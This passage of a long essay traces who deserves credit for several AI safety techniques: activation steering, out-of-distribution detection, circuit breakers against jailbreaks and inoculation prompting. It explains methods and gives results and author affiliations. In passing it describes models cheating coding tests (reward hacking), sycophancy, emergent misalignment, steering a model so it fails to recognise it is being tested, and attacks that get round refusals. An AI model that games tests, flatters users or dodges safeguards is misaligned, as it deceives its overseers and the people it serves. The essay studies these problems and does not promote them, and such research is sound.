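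Suppose the four papers share the credit for steering equally, each paper's authors split its share equally, and anyone with two affiliations counts half for each. Universities then get about 40% of the credit. If the Allen Institute counts as academic, academia gets about 57%. So even under the employer rule, whether academia produced most of activation steering depends on how one classifies the Allen Institute.

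Classifying the papers by motive works no better. Turner's group, which had the closest ties to the alignment community, introduced its method as a way to control a model's output that takes little compute, and didn't open with catastrophic risk. The Harvard group began with factual errors, but also warned that training a model to please its raters could reward it for deceiving them. Zou's group included an appendix on existential risk in a paper with authors from seven universities.

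### What the groups wrote about one another

The Harvard authors evidently read both the academic and the alignment literature. They cited Subramani's paper and Turner's forum post in the first version of their paper. They also cited other posts from the alignment forums and thanked Olah and Nanda for discussions. Grants from the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work.

Turner's group did too. Their preprint credits Subramani's group and an MIT group that included Jacob Andreas with pioneering the general approach, which Turner's group calls activation engineering. It also states that Li's group developed a similar method independently. This is plausible even though Li's group cited the forum post, because the post came out only weeks before the Harvard preprint, and the experiments must have been well under way by then.

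Later accounts have given Subramani less credit. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a LessWrong post, names Turner's group as the first to extract vectors for concepts from a language model's activations and steer with them. It treats earlier steering vectors as a different kind of work, such as making a model output an exact sentence. That fairly describes Subramani's first experiment, but it leaves out the one on reviews, which did steer by a concept. The claim can still be defended on the narrower ground that Subramani's group found its vectors by optimisation, while Turner's group recorded them directly.

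Whether Turner's group published before Li's depends on whether a forum post counts as publication, since Li's group was first to release a preprint. A commenter on Turner's original post argued for counting only preprints, because otherwise people would rush out fragments to claim priority before doing careful work. That concern has some merit, but it would be odd to apply that standard here, since the post had already reached the researchers most likely to use it, and Li's group at Harvard had read and cited it.

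### Belinkov's complaint

In a 2023 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Belinkov called *Representation Engineering* important and was pleased that it aimed to make language models fairer and safer. But he wrote that "it fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and better baselines.

He had a good case. In the first version, Zou's group wrote that their view of representations "currently has no analogue in machine learning", although NLP researchers had been studying the geometry of representations for years. The last step of their reading method fits a linear model to activations, but their account of related work left out Subramani's work and the standard papers on linear probes. They did cite academic research on word vectors, on concept directions in image models and on erasing concepts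 from language models, as well as work Belinkov had co-written on editing a model's factual knowledge.

A later version added papers on linear probes. Belinkov's post may have prompted the change, though a reviewer could easily have asked for it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his complaint as an example of academics' frustration with the mechanistic interpretability community. But 13 of the paper's 21 authors listed a university, including four professors: Sanmi Koyejo, Dawn Song, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter. Most of the other nine were students. Eleven authors listed the Center for AI Safety, four of them alongside a university. Zou and Hendrycks, the first and last authors, both listed the center, and Zou also listed Carnegie Mellon.

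"Representation Engineering" also contrasts its approach with mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as trying to explain a network from its smallest parts upwards. It argues that researchers should start from whole patterns of activity instead. If mechanistic interpretability is defined by its technical approach, the paper is a critique of it. If it is defined as a cultural community, the paper belongs to it only if work with four professors among its authors counts as coming from outside academia.

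The Harvard paper appeared four months earlier, used the same benchmark, and cited three works on probing, including Belinkov's own survey. Its authors also had ties to people in mechanistic interpretability. The difference seems to come from how carefully each group searched the literature, and neither a university post nor a connection to the alignment community determines that.

### Complaints within the alignment community

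*Representation Engineering* credited Turner's group from its first version, which cites their preprint and four of their earlier blog posts and describes what their method does. Zou's group also compared their control methods with Turner's. One forum reader objected that Turner's was the only rival method in the main text's comparisons, and asked why Li's was absent. In a later version of its own paper, Turner's group described Zou's group as having followed its work.

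When Turner's group published its forum post in May 2023, Dan Hendrycks asked for a more thorough account of related work, remarking that empirical papers usually mention ten or more related papers. He had been looking for a paper on task arithmetic, which takes the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task and adds it to the weights. He eventually found it in a footnote. One of the post's authors replied that the post cited fourteen papers, but that confusing formatting had hidden most of them. The group moved the material into the main text.

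Five months later, Belinkov faulted a paper co-written by Hendrycks for much the same thing. In 2024 Zou and Hendrycks complained again, this time that a forum post by Andy Arditi, Nanda and others did not credit *Representation Engineering*. Arditi's group had found a single direction that largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Zou's group had already used steering to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Arditi's group added the credit when pressed. One onlooker thought the complaint had improved the post, but regretted that each side seemed to assume bad faith in the other.

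All of these people were in or near the alignment community, so a division between that community and academia can't explain their disputes. The disputes look more like ordinary arguments over priority among people working quickly on the same subject. Turner made a claim of his own in 2024, after Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that it had steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He recalled that in January 2023 he had given steering a 60% chance of becoming a big deal for language models, and said this was well before anyone had tried steering vectors on them. The forecast was impressive, but his own paper names people who had tried them in 2022.

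### From word vectors to steering vectors

The oldest part of the method is the idea that subtracting one vector, or list of numbers, from another can isolate a meaning. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularised word2vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The standard demonstration takes the vector for "king", subtracts the one for "man", adds the one for "woman", and gets a vector close to the one for "queen".

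Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this arithmetic as a source of both task arithmetic and steering vectors, naming Subramani's and Turner's papers as examples. They add that the methods word2vec made famous had appeared earlier in research on distributional semantics, the study of meaning through patterns of word use. Interest in analysing single-word vectors faded when critics showed that the vectors often reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning, and that their interesting properties didn't always affect a model's behaviour.

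Steering partly answers the second criticism, because a change in output after adding a vector shows that the direction affects behaviour. But it doesn't show that the direction's label is correct. A "truth" vector might work by making a model more cautious, as the rise in "I have no comment" answers suggests.

Activation steering had other precedents. Computer vision researchers had added a "smile" vector to generated faces by 2016, and in 2019 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues steered a language model by using a classifier to adjust its activations as it wrote. Turner's group cited both lines of work, and Li's cited Dathathri. Under the ancestry rule, activation steering is therefore academic with few qualifications. That classification means more here than it did for RLHF and the *Port-Royal Logic*, because the steps from activation steering's ancestors are shorter.

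### Merton and multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery, most of them involving two discoverers. He thought many more cases went unrecorded, because scientists often abandon their work when they learn that someone has beaten them to it. In his account, a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge is available and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

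Activation steering fits the second half of this account well. By 2023 anyone could download capable language models, the vector arithmetic was a decade old, and many researchers wanted a cheaper way to control models than retraining them. The groups also started from different problems. Subramani's group wanted to control style, Li's group was trying to close the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs, and Turner had been studying an agent in a maze.

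It is harder to establish that the four papers were independent discoveries. Turner's group knew of Subramani's paper by the time it published its own, and Zou's group described its research as building on a line that included both Li and Turner. Only Li's and Turner's groups have a strong claim to have reached similar methods separately, though they shared published precedents. Subramani's paper is better described as a precedent, Li's and Turner's as a probable double discovery, and Zou's as an extension.

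Even a double discovery affects the argument about credit. One of the two groups worked at a university with public money, and the other came mostly from a fellowship programme and the alignment forums. If either group had not existed, the other would probably have produced something close to activation steering within a few months. It's therefore hard to argue that the technique needed either the alignment community or the universities. Either group might still have changed the speed and direction of the work that followed. Turner's version was the easiest to try because it required only two prompts and no training data.

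### Persona vectors and later use

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Jack Lindsey and others applied the method to a model's character, in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A user describes a trait, such as sycophancy, in ordinary language. A second model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to reveal it. The researchers subtract the first model's average activations for answers without the trait from its average for answers that show it, and call the result a persona vector. The subtraction is essentially the one that had worked best at Harvard two years earlier, and the main advance was to automate the rest of the process.

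The researchers used the vectors to monitor a trait, suppress it and flag training data likely to cause it. They also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. They tested this on fairly small open models, so the experiments don't show how well it would work on a frontier model.

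Frontier labs have also used steering in safety tests. Anthropic, for example, used it to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The researchers wanted to observe the model's behaviour, not improve it.

University and industry researchers also kept working on the method, and by 2026 its origins no longer seemed to matter much to them. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) lists Turner's paper in its bibliography alongside others from ICLR and a NeurIPS workshop, and the entry doesn't indicate that the work began on a forum.

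## Anomaly detection and circuit breakers: researchers with university and nonprofit posts

Dan Hendrycks, Andy Zou and Zico Kolter co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, and none of them belongs clearly to either academia or the alignment community. Hendrycks first studied image and text classifiers at academic institutions and now directs an alignment nonprofit. Zou has listed a company, a university and a nonprofit as affiliations on a single paper. Kolter runs a university department and sits on OpenAI's board.

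Their work includes two techniques made eight years apart. Anomaly detection identifies inputs unlike those in a model's training data, and circuit breakers interrupt a language model as it begins to write something harmful. Donors worried about advanced AI also funded university research on anomaly detection, which makes it a good test of the funding rule.

### Several employers at once

Bylines, lecture slides and announcements show which posts the three men held on particular dates, though not when they started.

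| Date | Hendrycks | Zou | Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Berkeley, for work done at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | – | – |
| 2021 | Berkeley | – | – |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety | Carnegie Mellon |
| June 2024 | Gray Swan, Center for AI Safety | Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety | Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon |
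| August 2024 | – | – | Carnegie Mellon, Gray Swan, Bosch, OpenAI's board |

Gray Swan is a startup that specialises in AI safety and security. Hendrycks helped to found it but later chose to divest.

Hendrycks and Zou had worked together since at least 2020, when they published MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge, with Burns, Steinhardt and others. They later designed PixMix, which repeatedly mixes training images with complicated pictures such as fractals. *Early 2022 paper round up part 2* reported on LessWrong that PixMix improved accuracy no more than rival methods but helped much more with detecting anomalies and handling corrupted images. The post presented a computer vision method to the alignment community as safety research.

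Kolter's posts are the hardest to label. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee while he directed Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. The announcement also listed him as chief technical advisor at Gray Swan and chief expert at Bosch. He now chairs the committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on human feedback, is joining the committee too. The two will do the same job on it, although Kolter is a department head and Christiano founded an alignment nonprofit.

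### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten to any picture, including a picture of something else. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a way to detect when this happens that takes little computation.

The classifier gives each class a score, z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

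p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

With only two options, softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest softmax probability and treated a low value as a sign that the input was unfamiliar or that the classifier had made a mistake. With three classes and a threshold of 0.9, scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 0.98, so the system accepts the answer, while scores of 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.67, so it raises an alarm.

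They measured performance by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 50%. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar example gets a higher top probability than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
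| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Blogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The last column shows why these probabilities should not be read as confidence. When given random noise, the digit classifier assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted. The method still worked fairly well because the classifier usually assigned higher probabilities to its predictions on real digits. The method did badly on blogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers.

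Hendrycks and Gimpel called the method a baseline because they wanted other researchers to beat it. They beat it themselves in some tests. On speech, adding a network that scored how normal an input looked raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. They also set out standard tasks and measures, which may have mattered more than the detector. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline "nontrivial to surpass". Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this praise isn't independent.

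Others had surpassed the baseline on particular tests by then. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, reported cutting the share of unfamiliar images that a detector missed from 34.7% to 4.3%. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich improved on the baseline by training the network to be unsure about a large, varied collection of unrelated examples. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the false positive rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% when the true positive rate was 95%. The network also became better at detecting kinds of anomaly that were not in the collection, but random noise was not an adequate substitute for real examples.

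The 2016 baseline is academic under most of the rules. Both authors listed academic institutions, and they presented the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their motives were mixed. They began with the example of a medical system that fails to flag a doubtful diagnosis, then wrote that detecting errors is "of great concern to AI Safety", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Christiano and others. The only support they acknowledged was a donation of graphics cards from NVIDIA, so a strict funding rule would credit the technique to NVIDIA.

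### Interrupting harmful output

Most language models learn to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around this. Developers can train a model against each known trick, but this may not protect it from new ones and can make it worse at ordinary tasks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the internal states from which a model produces harmful text, regardless of the prompt.

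The method builds on representation engineering. It starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other gets a small set of trainable additions. Training also requires two collections of text, one of harmful answers and the other of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. Both copies read the same text, and training adjusts the second copy to minimise

a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖

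Here h and h′ are the activations of the frozen and trainable copies on harmful text, and g and g′ are their activations on ordinary text. The cosine of two lists of activations is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The second term is the distance between g and g′, so it penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text.

Suppose the frozen copy's activations on a harmful passage are (3, 4). If the trainable copy also produces (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and so is the penalty (before weighting by a). If it learns to produce (4, −3) instead, the cosine and the penalty are both 0. Producing (−3, −4) would not lower the penalty further, because the formula replaces negative cosines with zero. At the start of training b is zero, and by the end a and b are equal, so the model first learns to break the harmful states and then increasingly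 to preserve everything else.

RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction. Zou's group found that a version of RMU's loss failed to converge in their setting, while the right-angle version was more stable.

They reported how often two open models complied with harmful requests under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions.

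| Model | Version | Average harmful compliance | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Trained against a known attack | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Circuit breakers cut compliance with harmful requests by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama, with almost no loss of ability. For a model that acts by calling other software, the cut was more than 80%. However, Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in one check. Protection was also strongest against the kinds of harm that appeared in training, and the researchers claimed it only for single exchanges, not long conversations.

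Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier to monitor its activations, stopping the output if the score for any word crossed a threshold. This is closer to Hendrycks's 2016 method and to the probes that NLP researchers had used for years. The best classifier did almost as well as circuit breakers on Mistral, letting through 14.3% of harmful requests compared with 11.2% in the same five tests. But the attackers in those tests didn't know about the classifier, so the comparison favors it.

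The following month, Schwinn (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the method may be less robust than claimed, because stronger attacks could defeat it. By 2025, researchers used both techniques mainly as standards of comparison, measuring new anomaly detectors against the 2016 baseline and new defences against circuit breakers.

### An academic share of 0%, 13% or 30%

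The employer rule gives three different answers for circuit breakers, depending on how the title page is read. If any university affiliation makes an author academic, universities get 30% of the credit, because three of the ten authors listed Carnegie Mellon. If each author's tenth is split equally among the institutions they listed, Carnegie Mellon gets 13%, the Center for AI Safety 18% and Gray Swan 68%. According to the footnotes, Zou and Matt Fredrikson did the work while at Gray Swan, and Kolter took part as an adviser to the company, so universities get no credit if the footnotes are followed.

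I put little weight on any of these figures as a measure of where the skill came from. Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter were still university researchers when they worked for a company, and the training rule would reflect that.

The motive for the work is also unclear, because the paper opens by discussing misuse, defamation and copyright, and only later suggests that the method might reduce power-seeking or dishonesty.

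### Where Hendrycks draws the line

Hendrycks prefers to call the field "ML safety" rather than "alignment". By 2021 he was dividing it into four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering models (alignment) and reducing the hazards of deployment. Anomaly detection belongs under monitoring, and circuit breakers mostly under robustness. By this definition, a professor who makes image classifiers more reliable is doing safety research, even if catastrophic risk has never concerned them.

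In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a series of posts, "Pragmatic AI Safety", on the Alignment Forum. They shared the alignment community's concern about existential risk but disagreed with many of its methods. They urged readers to learn from how machine learning research had made progress, and to avoid safety work that also makes AI more powerful.

His criticism of mechanistic interpretability follows the same reasoning. In the circuit breaker paper, he and his co-authors wrote that earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits this way "have proven insufficient". They cited only one paper, *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which is weak support for a judgment about a whole approach. Zou's group thanked one of its authors, Xander Davies, for feedback on their own paper, and also thanked Casper, a critic of the interpretability community.

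Hendrycks divides researchers by their methods, which splits the alignment community. Academics who study robustness are on his side, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers are on the other. He has a stake in this division, since he helped develop the main rival to mechanistic interpretability and directs a nonprofit that promotes the broader field. But he was working on anomaly detection in 2016, before he did either, so his preference for this kind of research probably came first.

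### University projects on the Future of Life Institute's list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. In 2015 it ran a grant programme for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave $10 million and Open Philanthropy, according to its own records, gave $1,186,000. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 recipients. At least three university projects dealt directly with anomaly detection or robustness.

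| Recipient | Subject | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting failures and coping with new conditions | $255,160 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting and explaining anomalies | $200,000 |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | $121,642 |

Together they total $576,802, about 9% of the listed grants' $6.7 million sum, though the report's headline figure is $7.1 million. These were recommendations for projects lasting up to three years, and most recipients had received only a first instalment by the end of 2015.

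The same list includes $250,000 for MIRI, slightly less than Liang's grant, to study how to align superintelligence with human interests. It also includes $50,000 for Christiano, then at Berkeley, to study human oversight. The programme therefore funded both professors and the alignment community's founding institute.

According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a profile that FLI later updated, Dietterich's grant project produced a method for detecting objects from categories that a classifier has never seen. The method takes a sample of unlabelled data and an estimate of how much of it is unfamiliar. If the estimate isn't too low, the method can choose an alarm threshold that has a high probability of catching, say, 99% of the unfamiliar objects. The team presented the resulting paper at ICML in 2018. Its co-authors included Alan Fern, who had co-written one of the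 academic precedents for RLHF, and Hendrycks.

*Outlier Exposure*, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published that year, also acknowledges an FLI grant. It doesn't specify which one, but Dietterich's is the obvious candidate. The paper would count as alignment community work under the funding rule and as academic work under the employer, venue and ancestry rules.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $1.5 million over three years for Liang's work on safety and alignment, following earlier support in 2017, according to a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. In May 2020, it awarded about $2.3 million over five years to ten doctoral researchers, including Hendrycks, through the *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

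A later Open Philanthropy programme gave $15.7 million to projects on deep learning and alignment, nearly all at universities. Its categories included interpretability, human feedback and honest AI, but not robustness. The recipients included Klein, who co-wrote the CCS paper, and Krueger.

### Why a grant doesn't show shared aims

The funding rule is misleading partly because researchers sometimes take money from people who don't share their views, as Dietterich did. He had co-written a paper on testing anomaly detectors in 2013, a year before FLI existed, so its money supported an interest he already had. He also described the danger differently from many of FLI's donors, telling FLI that the big risk from AI is "the same as the big risk in any software system", namely that people build the wrong system and it does the wrong thing.

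Funders don't need researchers to share their views either. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which gives the reasons for Open Philanthropy's contribution, calls the 2015 programme an important step in developing a young field. A funder with that goal has good reason to pay an established professor for useful work, whatever the professor believes. Nearly 300 teams applied, and they had reason to use the call's words, "robust and beneficial", regardless of their views.

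The money is still relevant. In Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI researchers, said the grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", situations that a system's designers had not anticipated. He and Fern also gave a talk in MIRI's colloquium series in 2016, which is direct contact between the two communities.

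The grant may have changed what Dietterich worked on and whom he met, but he continued to do academic research. In the first year, his team spent unplanned time rebuilding its benchmark for anomaly detectors, partly because journal reviewers had criticised an earlier draft.

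## Inoculation prompting: a 2025 technique from fellowship programmes and a lab

Inoculation prompting keeps a language model from learning an unwanted behaviour present in its training data. In the training prompts, developers tell the model to behave that way, and they leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the technique in October 2025. Only two of their eighteen authors listed Anthropic as their employer, but Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude. Most of the others came from nonprofits and fellowship programmes, so the usual labels fit this technique worse than they fit any of the earlier techniques.

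### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want. The examples may teach more than they intended. If the solutions to a set of coding problems cheat by returning exactly the value that a test checks for, the model learns to write code and also to cheat. Removing the cheating or writing better tests can be expensive. Inoculation prompting leaves the answers alone and changes the requests:

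1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training examples.
2. Add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for it, such as an instruction to write code that passes only the given test.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual on the original answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model goes into use.

Training changes a model most on examples to which the model gave a low probability. An instruction to cheat already makes a cheating answer likely, so training on that answer pushes the model less towards cheating in general.

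In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with two harmless traits. They took 2,000 school maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same answers three times, changing only the instruction. They then tested each version with a neutral instruction to be concise.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
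|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model inoculated against Spanish answered in English and in capitals 75% of the time, even though none of the training answers was in English. The model trained with the neutral instruction learned both traits. The inoculated model's rate fell to 35% when the researchers changed the test prompt, dropping the request to be concise and telling the model only that it was a helpful assistant.

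### Choosing the instruction

The second paper has the same main title. In it, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketched a formula for how much of a trait the model will learn:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

The change in the trait is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for cheating, and the untrained model scores 10 by default and 80 when told to cheat. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the default score by only 10, to 20, while ordinary training raises it to 90. If a weaker instruction brought the untrained model only to 30, inoculated training would raise the default score to 70.

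Developers can therefore compare instructions before any training by checking which one best produces the bad behaviour. In the researchers' tests, this measure correlated with how well an instruction worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. It didn't help with a base model that didn't follow instructions. Wording could also make a large difference. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

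The formula also explains why one experiment failed. The researchers tried to teach a model empathy without playfulness, but asking for playful answers made the untrained model more empathetic too, so training taught it little of either.

### What the two groups tested

Wichers and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could still learn something useful from flawed data. They paired four skills with four bad habits:

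- writing Python and cheating on tests
- rating restaurant reviews and relying on a misleading cue
- solving maths problems and agreeing with users who are wrong
- writing persuasively and being abusive

Inoculation reduced the bad habit in all four cases without much loss of skill. On the coding task, models trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example contained a cheating solution.

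Tan and colleagues concentrated on traits that spread beyond the training task. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed most of this effect on three datasets, though the inoculated models still wrote insecure code. Both groups tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to later work.

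### A coordinated double discovery

The groups announced their papers on the same day in a joint forum post, also called *Inoculation prompting* (2025). They had learned of each other's work too late to merge the projects, so they agreed on a release date and a name, which Tan's group had proposed. This went much better than the arguments over activation steering, and the groups wrote in the post that they were grateful everyone had cared more about impact than personal credit.

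Two groups discovered the technique, and their members already had a good deal in common. The post mentions a third, concurrent project that applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Three of that project's eight authors, including Nevan Wichers, also worked on the Wichers paper. Another, Alexander Turner, had led the forum group on activation steering.

Several earlier results had suggested that inoculation could work. The original paper on emergent misalignment, from early 2025, reported that insecure code did not make a model broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples requested it for educational purposes. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke were among its authors, so they had already seen a form of inoculation work. The inventors of persona vectors had tried adding one to a model's activations during training, which serves the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. On the forum,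 a commenter pointed out that Vivek Hebbar had suggested a similar experiment in a post called "When does training a model change its goals?"

Wichers's group also found that inoculation did better than the nearest academic alternative, a method by Kaifeng Lyu, Sanjeev Arora and others that leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds a safety instruction at test time.

### Eighteen authors and nine affiliations

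The bylines give these affiliations:

| Paper | Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | University College London, Center on Long-Term Risk | Daniel Tan |
| | McGill University, Center on Long-Term Risk | Anders Woodruff |
| | Center on Long-Term Risk | Niels Warncke, Arun Jose, Maxime Riché, Mia Taylor |
| | UK AI Security Institute | David Demitri Africa |
| Wichers and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows | Nevan Wichers, Aram Ebtekar |
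| | MATS | Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Christine Ye, Emil Ryd, Neil Rathi |
| | Constellation | Henry Sleight |
| | Redwood Research | Alex Mallen |
| | Anthropic | Fabien Roger, Samuel Marks |

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a nonprofit concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Constellation, also a nonprofit, runs a research centre in Berkeley. Seven people were on fellowship programmes and two were lab employees. Tan and Woodruff listed universities in their bylines, but nobody was listed as a student. Any of the seven fellows could still have been enrolled at a university.

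According to the contribution statements, Wichers ran the experiments on the four main tasks and wrote the first draft, and Ebtekar developed the theory. Three of the MATS fellows built a proof of concept. Mallen, Sleight and both Anthropic employees were advisers. On the other paper, Tan set the direction and did most of the experiments and writing. Africa, the only government employee, gave feedback on later versions.

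Institutions are less careful when they claim the results. The UK AI Security Institute includes Tan and colleagues' paper among its own research on its website, although only one of the seven authors listed the institute. Anthropic says in its summary of Wichers and colleagues' paper that the research was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, although only two of the eleven authors listed that programme and five listed MATS.

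### How a fellowship works

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months with mentors from Anthropic. Under the original terms in *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows received $2,100 a week, and the programme budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs. Mentors suggested projects and held weekly research meetings. Fellows did not work from Anthropic's offices, but those near San Francisco or London could use workspaces that also housed other safety researchers.

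By 2026 Anthropic was offering fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, so a four-month placement costs about $125,000. Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship. Universities now also send people to the programme. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, for instance, advertises it to graduate students.

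The company therefore pays the fellows, supervises them and has a say in what they study, but papers list them as "Anthropic Fellows", not Anthropic staff. They also work mostly with models that outsiders can use. Wichers and colleagues ran their main experiments on small open models, and Tan's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through a service open to customers. Neither project seems to have needed a lab's private models, so access to such models can't explain why this work came from fellowships and a nonprofit instead of a university department.

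MATS is an independent nonprofit funded mainly by donors. It recruits mentors from labs, nonprofits and universities, so a fellow's supervisor may work for an organisation that doesn't employ or pay the fellow. The Wichers paper lists its five fellows under MATS, and readers have to check the contribution statement to learn that Anthropic and Redwood researchers advised the project.

People also pass through several programmes quickly. The maths task in the Wichers paper came from a project that Azarbal and others did in spring 2025 at SPAR, another mentoring programme. By October her affiliation was MATS. Anyone counting co-authors would record each placement as a new link between institutions, even if it lasted only a few months.

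### From a forum post to Claude

Anthropic took up the technique within weeks. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) cite a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic that applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. That work used production reinforcement learning, which neither October paper had tested. Africa and Holmes also cite Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, which describe using inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. Its use in a commercial model shows that Anthropic found the method worthwhile, but not how much it contributed.

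Later studies have found that inoculation hides a behaviour more than it removes it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1 and found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best brought a behaviour back put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This second result is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family.

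Some of the criticism came from the technique's inventors. The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that part of the measured benefit comes from training on any fixed prompt, regardless of its content, though its authors couldn't determine how much. Africa and Holmes attribute this argument to Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on Tan's paper.

Africa and Holmes tried to close the loophole. They replaced the English instruction with an invented word that the model learns and developers delete before release, so users can't type it. They compared this with the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which mixes inoculated examples with clean ones. After training on reckless sports advice, one model gave misaligned answers to prompts with the English instruction 32% of the time under the older method and 0.1% under theirs. Their method failed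 on sycophancy and harassment. By then Africa had moved from the UK AI Security Institute to an organisation called Resolution, so the employer rule would classify his two papers on inoculation differently.

### Six rules for one technique

| Rule | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly an alignment nonprofit, with at least 14% for universities | Fellowships, nonprofits and a lab, with nothing for universities |
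| Training | Universities and alignment organisations | Universities and fellowship programmes, in unknown proportions |
| Funding | Mainly alignment donors | Anthropic, and MATS's donors |
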